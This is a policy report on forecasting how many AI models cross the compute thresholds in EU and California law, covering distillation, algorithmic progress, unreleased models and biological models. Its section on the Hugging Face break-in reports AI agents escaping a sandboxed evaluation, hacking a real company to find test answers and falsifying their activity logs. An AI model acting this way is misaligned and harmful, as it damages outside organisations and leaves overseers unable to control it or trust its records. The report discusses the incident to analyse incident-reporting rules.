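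The table compares the two forecasts, with Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges in brackets. All the figures are running totals.

| Date | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 |
| Start of 2028 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
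| Start of 2029 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Not stated |
| Start of 2030 | Beyond the forecast | Beyond the forecast | 235 |

The forecasts are close until 2027, but by the start of 2028 Epoch's median is at the top of Kumar and Manning's range. This is probably partly because Kumar and Manning assume that compute grows more slowly and that the share used for training falls in 2027.

Both groups tested their methods on past data. Epoch fitted its forecasting model to data up to 2022, and its predictions of how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024 were off by five on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. Errors of this size matter little in a forecast of 235 models, but five is half of the ten models that Epoch expected above 10^26 by the start of 2026.

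Kumar and Manning found that their 90% ranges contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which makes the evidence weaker. Their estimate for 2024 is better evidence because they left that year out of the fit. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, when Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had still taken the size of the largest model from the data.

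### Why the list matters more than the chips

Epoch AI also varied one input at a time to see how much the count of models above 10^26 changed. At first the count depends heavily on how many models are close to the largest run. This hardly matters by 2030, when the largest runs and the models close to them are all far above 10^26. The total number of notable models and the shape of the distribution matter throughout. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of the one from 2017 can change the count by a factor of two.

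Hardware efficiency and the length of training runs matter least. Epoch is uncertain about them by a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030. The earlier example of 100 models shows why faster chips add little once the threshold is well below the frontier. With the largest run at 10^29 FLOP, the threshold catches 53 models. Suppose 25 more fall below it, using between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the largest run's compute. If all chips were twice as fast, every model's compute would double and about seven or eight of those 25 would cross the threshold. If developers instead released twice as many notable models, the count would rise by 53.

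The two main inputs come from Epoch's list of notable models with known training compute. Kumar and Manning used the same list, so both forecasts have the same gaps. At the 10^23 threshold, those gaps left only 84 of 324 known models.

Kumar and Manning tried a correction for the missing smaller models. In their main forecast, each tenfold increase in model size brings roughly a tenfold increase in the compute devoted to models of that size. They lowered that increase to between threefold and fivefold, which leaves more compute for smaller models. The median number of models above the European threshold of 10^25 at the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359, with a range of 205 to 637. Above the American threshold of 10^26, it rose only from 81 to 113. Kumar and Manning had no data to show how large the correction should be, but the European count appears much more sensitive to gaps in the list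 than the American one.

Changing the share of compute that goes to training has a smaller effect. If that share is 70% to 90%, as in another Epoch model, the median estimate is 105 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028. But those shares imply 46 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, almost twice as many as Epoch had found, so the lower shares seem more realistic.

Epoch's rising cost threshold for notable models complicates checking the forecast in 2030. The median inputs imply that the largest training run that year will use more than 10^29 FLOP. At the same price per operation, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost less than a thousandth as much and would not qualify as notable on cost. Developers could therefore train exactly 235 models above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch's list of notable models could still include far fewer.

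### Training runs, versions and developers

Epoch AI's forecast counts base models. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further. Epoch doesn't count variants separately because developers and their customers release too many for anyone to list. It concedes that some variants are important in their own right and that some legal frameworks may count each one.

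R1 used only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so this particular choice doesn't affect a count at 10^25 or 10^26. It would for larger models. Suppose one company trains a base model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it as a general assistant, a reasoning model, a coding model and a later update. A second company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it, and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model. For a threshold of 10^26, the possible counts are:

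| What the law counts | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training runs above the threshold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Released versions whose cumulative compute is above it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Developers with at least one such version | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An official who relied on the first total from a forecast but had to review every released version would have five times the expected work. Epoch AI expected 30 base models by the start of 2027. If each led to three released versions, a law that counted versions would cover 90. In California, the number of transparency reports depends on when a further-trained model counts as new, and the number of risk frameworks depends on how many developers there are. Neither forecast estimates the number of developers, which Epoch AI names as a priority for future research.

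Epoch AI left out the many variants of Llama 3.1-405B when it listed models above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's one-third rule for modifications by other companies puts the EU closer to Epoch's position.

But that list doesn't apply the base-model rule consistently. It has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the rule would count all three as one model.

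Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have separate entries. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's figures from December 2026 show almost identical pretraining loss for the two and for the version between them. Kaplan explains that reinforcement learning does not affect this measure, so the three models would be expected to match if they shared a base model. Separate training runs can also reach the same loss, so the match isn't proof. But if both guesses are right, applying Epoch's rule strictly would reduce its count of models above 10^25 from 33 to 30.

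A forecast also differs from a count of regulated models because laws have territorial and other limits. The EU's rules don't cover a model that a company offers only in China, and Kumar and Manning warn that their totals may be too high for this reason. Their totals could also be too low, because they did not count companies that modify someone else's model and take on duties themselves.

### Counting from the largest run

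Kumar and Manning also forecast the effect of a relative threshold. In their example, a regulator would identify the largest existing model and, for the next three months, cover every new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. The table compares the medians for this rule with the yearly increases in their medians for the two fixed thresholds.

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
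|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

The fixed thresholds catch more new models every year, while the relative threshold catches about the same number each year. A narrower relative threshold, covering models within a factor of about three of the largest, catches 6 to 8 a year. Widening it to a factor of about 32 catches 20 to 24.

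This steadiness follows largely from the way Kumar and Manning built the model. Let C be the year's total training compute and s the largest model's share of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 0.9 × C, and a typical one uses about 0.32 × s × C, so their number is

0.9 × C ÷ (0.32 × s × C) ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

The total, C, cancels out, so the count stays the same however fast the industry grows, unless the largest model's share changes. Kumar and Manning draw that share from the same range every year. At a share of 16%, roughly the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives about 18 models, a little above their simulated medians.

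The historical counts are less steady. There were 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The spread is still much narrower than at a fixed threshold of 10^23, where the observed total went from 2 to 54 over the same years. But future counts could be more volatile than the medians suggest. The 90% range for 2028 runs from 7 to 35, and Epoch's scenarios for 2030 run from 3 to 56, depending on how many companies can afford to keep up with the leader. A relative threshold would spare a regulator the steady growth in covered models that comes with a fixed one, but the regulator's workload would still depend on how concentrated the industry is.

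### The forecasts and the record so far

At 10^25, the early evidence fits the forecast. Epoch's count rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 by the middle of 2025. At the same pace, it would have reached about 42 by the end of the year, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 45. If all 22 doubtful models that Epoch set aside were above the threshold, the mid-2025 count would have been 55, which is within Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year.

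There is no comparable count for 2026. Epoch AI still gave the total as 33 in November 2026, but the newest models on its list had come out in spring 2025. An official who took that figure as current would plan for fewer than half of the 77 models that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of 2026.

Even less is known about the number above 10^26. Of the 33 models on that list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the Opus 4 estimate is speculative. Grok 4, released later, brings the total by September 2025 to two or three, depending on whether Opus 4 is counted. The forecasts for the end of that year were 7 and 10. Undisclosed training totals could explain the difference.

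The largest training run also seems to have grown more slowly than Epoch assumed. Growing 4.6 times a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2026, but the largest figure in Epoch's files that month was 5 × 10^26. Again, a developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP makes it less likely that secrecy explains the whole gap. It also shows that a record-setting model from a leading company isn't necessarily above 10^26. Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Opus models below the threshold were 4.5 to 4.8, and that Opus 5.5 was probably above it, along with Mythos and Fable. Nesov also suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training, in which case Epoch's rule would count them as one model. Anthropic may therefore have released many leading models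 in 2026 but added only two or three to the count.

Total spending has kept up with the forecasts, so a shortage of money does not explain the smaller runs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's has been growing threefold a year. But at Anthropic, less of the money than expected seems to have gone into very large individual runs. This is a problem for Kumar and Manning's method, which assumes that a fixed share of the industry's compute goes into released models. If companies spend more on experiments and on serving customers, that share is too high.

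The size of the correction depends on whether other developers resemble Anthropic. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026. If two-thirds of those were below the threshold, about six would remain, and the total at the start of 2027 would fall from 24 to 13, just inside the bottom of the 90% range. The same cut would lower Epoch's median from 30 to about 17, still above its conservative scenario of 10. If only Anthropic's models were smaller than expected, both totals would fall by only a few models.

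The EU's count would change less in either case. A model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^26 would drop out of the American count, but it would stay in the European one, which includes models that used more than 10^25 FLOP.

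## Checking for capable models below the line

A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may be as capable as some models above that threshold. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In each row of the table, two models have nearly the same score, but one used far more training compute.

| More compute | FLOP | Score | Less compute | FLOP | Score | Ratio of compute |
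|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 125.5 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 | Qwen-2.5 72B (September 2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 129.3 | 5 |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 138.7 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 4 × 10^24 | 139.3 | 115 |

Grok-3 is at almost five times the American threshold, while R1 is below even the European one. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the models in each pair are comparable but may not be equal. GPT-4's compute figure is also speculative. But errors of this kind are unlikely to explain a 115-fold gap.

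Models trained with equal compute can also differ widely in ability. Falcon-180B, from September 2023, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 111.3. R1 took about the same amount 16 months later and scores 28 points more, the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and o3. Better training methods account for part of R1's gain. The rest can come from reinforcement learning, distillation, and letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it.

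### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The 95% range for the halving time was five to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, estimated that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year.

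If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from one amount to another is

years = log(old amount ÷ new amount) ÷ log(r)

A capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach therefore takes 10^25 about 2.1 years later at the threefold rate, or about 1.3 years later at the sixfold rate. The last column of the next table shows the effect of each rate since October 2023, when American officials chose the 10^26 threshold.

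| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 for what would have taken 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 range) | 3.9 years | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the 2024 range) | 1.4 years | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold (2025 estimate) | 1.3 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The result also falls below the EU's threshold at three of the four rates. At the price Epoch estimates for Llama 2-70B, the threefold rate cuts the cost of such a model from about $140 million to $4.5 million, even if chips get no cheaper.

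The two studies disagree partly because the earlier one measured how well models predict text, while the later one measured benchmark scores, which also improve with training after the initial run. Comparing individual models gives even less stable answers. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 alone would imply a fourteenfold fall in required compute per year, or about fivefold if GPT-4 used a third of the compute that Epoch estimates.

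The rate may also have risen. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, and progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Larger training runs also raise scores, but the largest known runs have grown more slowly than Epoch assumed. Better methods, or more computation at the time of use, therefore probably explain much of the acceleration. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and a small company that doesn't know them can't train as efficiently.

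How much this matters for a fixed threshold depends on the danger the law addresses. Some dangers begin at a particular level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. The compute needed for that ability keeps falling, so models that have it will eventually be below any fixed threshold. Other dangers are unknown until somebody builds a model more capable than any before it. A fixed threshold should work better for these, since the biggest developers also use the better methods and their largest models should be the first to show new abilities. But this assumes that the most capable models also use the most training compute, and some of Anthropic's record-setting models in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

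### Cheap improvements after the main run

Reinforcement learning counts toward the training compute total in both California and the EU, but it can add a lot of ability for little compute. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129.8 on Epoch's index, and the reasoning model o1, released a month later, scores 142.3. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for most of that 12.5-point difference if OpenAI built o1 on a model about as capable as GPT-4o, but less of it if the underlying model was much better.

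OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train o1. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and adds a fifth as much for reinforcement learning, the proportion DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still under the American threshold. Such totals won't stay under the threshold if developers keep increasing the proportion of reinforcement learning. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning reaches 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the law covers it.

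Distillation leaves a larger gap, because the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count toward the student's total. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and use its answers to train a student with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the teacher would count as a frontier model under California law, even if the student had most of the teacher's abilities.

A small experiment from 2025 shows how little compute it can take to train a student model on another model's output. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues took an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On a test of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the model solved 8 before this training and 15 after.

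If each chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second, the extra training took no more than 16 × 26 × 60 × 10^15, or 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, Alibaba's original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much. No plausible compute threshold would distinguish the two models. The test was narrow, though, and a student model trained on mathematics doesn't acquire all of its teacher model's other capabilities.

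Muennighoff and colleagues then made the model continue reasoning when it was about to stop, and it solved 17 of the 30 problems, two more than before. That gain is weak evidence by itself, but the approach is now standard in reasoning models. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much compute, and none of that is training compute.

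Counting the computation used to run a model toward the legal total would hardly help. If 700 copies of this model each wrote 10 million tokens, they would perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations in total, about one seventy-thousandth of the American threshold. That use could be very dangerous but would still involve far less computation than the training run.

A developer could also plan its training deliberately so that the total it must count stays just under a threshold.

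### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known test of California's law came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no supervision. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, so it had turned off some of its usual safeguards and confined them to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

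Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reported that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents were responsible.

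Under SB 53, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the break-in to the public.

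### Which condition kept it out

SB 53 could have excluded the incident through either the 10^26-operation threshold that defines a frontier model or the conditions that make an incident reportable. Snow and the spokesperson were both talking about the reporting conditions.

The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois define them identically. Three require actual harm:

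- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), steals them or alters them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, such as serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars of damage;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.

The break-in injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, so none of these applied. The fourth category, which doesn't require harm, covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

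In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met all of them. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide it. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations arguably didn't apply. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet because the damage was far below the scale the law describes.

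The case for reporting became stronger after Snow testified. In late August, METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, which looks much more like deception. SB 53 also lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen. The state could still reasonably conclude that this attack did not materially increase the risk of a disaster on the scale the law requires. But a developer has 15 days to report an incident, and the evidence of deception took more than a month to become public.

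Some accounts of the law make it sound narrower than it is. The California State Assembly's paper mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or more than a billion dollars of damage, and omits the fourth category. It also applies the $500 million revenue test to incident reporting, although every frontier developer must report incidents. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant the compute threshold, her remark conflicts with Epoch's estimates that Grok-3 and Grok 4 were both above 10^26 by then.

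There is no public evidence that the compute threshold excluded the break-in. Arnold and Llerena call both models frontier models, and their doubts all concern the definition of an incident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. The request concerns how models are monitored and what conduct should count as an incident.

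The California Government Operations Agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is consistent with this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting among the report's main recommendations but does not list any change to the compute threshold.

However, OpenAI has not published a training total for either model, so their legal status is uncertain. Soon after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26. The next table shows what would have happened in each case if California had changed one or both conditions beforehand.

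| Change to SB 53 | If both models were above 10^26 | If both were between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Compute threshold lowered to 10^25 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Break-ins without injury included | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Both changes | Reportable | Reportable |

Lowering the compute threshold alone would have made no difference in either case. The definition of an incident was therefore enough to exclude the break-in, and the compute threshold was at most a second reason for excluding it.

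Other proposals with the same compute threshold support this conclusion. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but that bill also had a threshold of 10^26 operations. The federal FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, and three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the bill. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI did notify the authorities in the EU. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, but its reporting rules also differ, so the lower threshold may not be why OpenAI notified them.

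The compute threshold may matter more for similar incidents at Anthropic. An Anthropic manager testified at the August hearing that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)). SB 53 didn't cover those cases either. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. If the models in the three cases were among them, widening California's definition of an incident wouldn't require Anthropic to report the cases, because an incident has to involve a frontier model.

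### Testing the filter argument

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold is only a first filter and need not catch every dangerous model. If OpenAI's two models were above 10^26, the break-in is poor evidence that 10^26 is too high, because the threshold already covered the right company and the right models. The failure would then lie in the reporting rules, under which the state learns about an incident only if people have already been hurt or a complicated test of deception is met.

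It is better evidence that a filter is useful only if something follows it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. In this case the reporting rule generated none, and the state depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal and on outside investigators whose access OpenAI limited. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the break-in (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the state can sue only over incidents it knows about.

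The reply is weaker for models below the threshold. It is acceptable for a filter to miss some dangerous models if there is another way to catch them. The European Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, but SB 53 has no similar provision. Even if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations broke into a company and people died, SB 53 would not require its developer to report the incident.

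Such models will become more common. Suppose that one of OpenAI's two models took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the threefold rate, another developer could match its abilities with less than 10^26 FLOP about seven and a half months later, around the end of February 2027. At the sixfold rate, this would take about four and a half months, so a developer with the best methods could have done it by the end of November 2026.

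## Checking for models that the lists miss

A capable model below the threshold still appears in Epoch's database, where an official can notice it, but other models are missing from the database. Some are never released outside the companies that trained them, and others do specialised work that Epoch covers thinly. Many are altered copies of listed models, and a few are documented mainly in Chinese or another language that Epoch's staff are less likely to search.

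Every model missing from the lists lowers the count, but it affects the choice of threshold only if knowing about it would have led officials to choose differently. This could happen, for example, if the model is the largest in the world or is dangerous despite using very little compute.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists, so a model that a company uses only internally stays off the list unless the company mentions it. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, including one that the company had not released. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's figures, which include three unreleased models.

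The table gives the values that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. A lower loss is better. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they cannot be compared with Epoch's scores.

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (released) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
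| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. It leads Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale, by 6.9 points, which is more than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A database of released models is therefore out of date even if Epoch adds every model on the day it comes out.

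Anthropic didn't publish the training compute of the three internal models. Its statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP covers only the models it released, so any of the three could be above the American threshold.

California's law can apply to such models, because it can cover a developer as soon as training starts. A large frontier developer must address the risks of using a model internally in its framework, and must send the state summaries of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

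Very little of this information becomes public. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the California Legislature defined as making the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation doesn't count. The legislature also exempted the summaries on internal use from the state's public records law. California could therefore know about a model that Epoch cannot list. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send summaries, so the state might learn of their internal models only after a serious incident.

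A planned training run doesn't count until it starts. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. That also delays the earliest date California's definition could apply to the model.

The EU's rules instead depend on whether a model has been placed on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. However, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include internal use that is essential to a product or service for other people, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

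On that reading, a company probably has to comply if it uses an unreleased model to answer its European customers' questions, but probably not if it uses the model only to plan experiments. It is less clear whether a company has to comply when its unreleased model writes most of the code for a product that Europeans buy. A company that intends to sell its model in Europe may have to notify the Commission before training ends, so the Commission can learn about the model long before Epoch does.

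Unreleased models have little effect on a count of developers, because a company that has already crossed the threshold with one model doesn't cross it again with the next. They have more effect on a relative threshold. If the largest public run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that would start at 5 × 10^25. If a company had secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^27, the rule should have started at 2 × 10^26. The regulator would then be supervising models that the rule was meant to exempt, and nobody outside that company could identify the mistake.

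Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These would make the labs less opaque, but they wouldn't provide a list of models with the total compute used to train each one. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, and they would be better placed to compile such a list.

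### Biological models and the threshold of 10^23

Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing, and found none that a developer had made public. Gaps in its coverage of these fields therefore make almost no difference to a count at the main thresholds. They would matter under a lower threshold for a single field, which the United States had for a little over a year.

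Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A model trained on them can design new proteins or predict how a protein will fold, which is useful for developing medicines but might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Trump revoked the order, which ended the lower threshold, and California, New York and Illinois did not adopt it.

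The threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models would have covered very few of them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024) surveyed nearly a hundred models and plotted the training compute of 46. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, was above the threshold. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, so a threshold of 10^22 would have covered roughly ten times as many. About half of the models surveyed had no compute figure, and some of them could have added to either total.

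The word "primarily" left a gap that better data would not have closed. Epoch AI put the world's stock of known protein sequences at about 7 billion. At an average of 200 amino acids each, with one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens of text. If its developer added every known protein, biology would make up only 12% of the training data, and neither threshold in the order would cover the model. About 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of its training compute would still go to proteins, twice what was used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B.

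The 2024 survey also found that the compute behind biological models had grown eight to ten times a year. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) extended the dataset to more than 360 models and found that growth had been rapid from 2017 to 2021 and had then slowed. Ninefold growth each year would have taken the record from 6 × 10^23 in mid-2023 to more than 10^26 by early 2026, but the record did not get that high. If a legislator had raised the biological threshold in 2024 to keep pace with that forecast, it would not have covered any models.

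Two much larger surveys followed. Epoch AI's 2026 report *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* used language models to search about 34,000 papers for biological models released since September 2024. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) presented a separate index compiled by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

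| Survey | Models or tools | What it contains on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Nearly 100 | Figures plotted for 46, one of them above 10^23 |
| Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025 | More than 360 | New estimates, but no stated share of models |
| Zakaria, January 2026 | 1,131, from 76 countries | No totals; many tools need only modest compute |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196 | Figures for "only a small subset", from 10^17 to 10^24 |

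The last two counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Both are also incomplete. RAND Europe's team found 890 of its tools by searching the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches, so a literature search alone would have missed a fifth of them. Epoch relied mainly on papers and English search terms, left out about 165 paywalled papers, and had little information about models that drug companies build for themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) gives an example of such secrecy: Isomorphic Labs credits the gains of its new drug design engine to unpublished data and methods.

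With so few compute figures, nobody could say how many models a revived threshold of 10^23 would cover. Even complete figures might not make it a good threshold. Epoch AI thinks biological models are limited more by the amount and quality of data than by compute, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities most open to misuse.

The risk index tests this only indirectly, because its assessors rated tools by their capabilities and availability. Of the 57 leading tools they assessed closely, they rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Several of the red tools can do things like predict which mutations might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. More than 60% of the red tools are open source, so a government could not recall them. If the assessors had also recorded training compute, readers could check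 whether the red tools used more of it than the other 44. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* recommends that governments regularly survey the published literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities, which doesn't require compute figures.

Current laws mostly don't apply to these models, and changing the laws' compute thresholds wouldn't change that. California's law covers only foundation models, so a model that only designs proteins would be exempt even if its developer used 10^27 operations to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a weather forecasting model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model outside the rules. xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained with more than the Commission's figure of 10^23 FLOP, but it produces protein sequences, not language, images or video.

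Leaving these models outside the rules matters in practice because few of them have documented safeguards. In the 2026 survey, Epoch found such safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other biological models.

### Modified copies of existing models

Anyone can download an open model and train it further. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025 and that a growing number were modified versions of others. Constellation Research quotes later figures from the company showing 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Users added 180 to 210 more every day in the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, new Qwen derivatives outnumber the models in Epoch's database after about three weeks.

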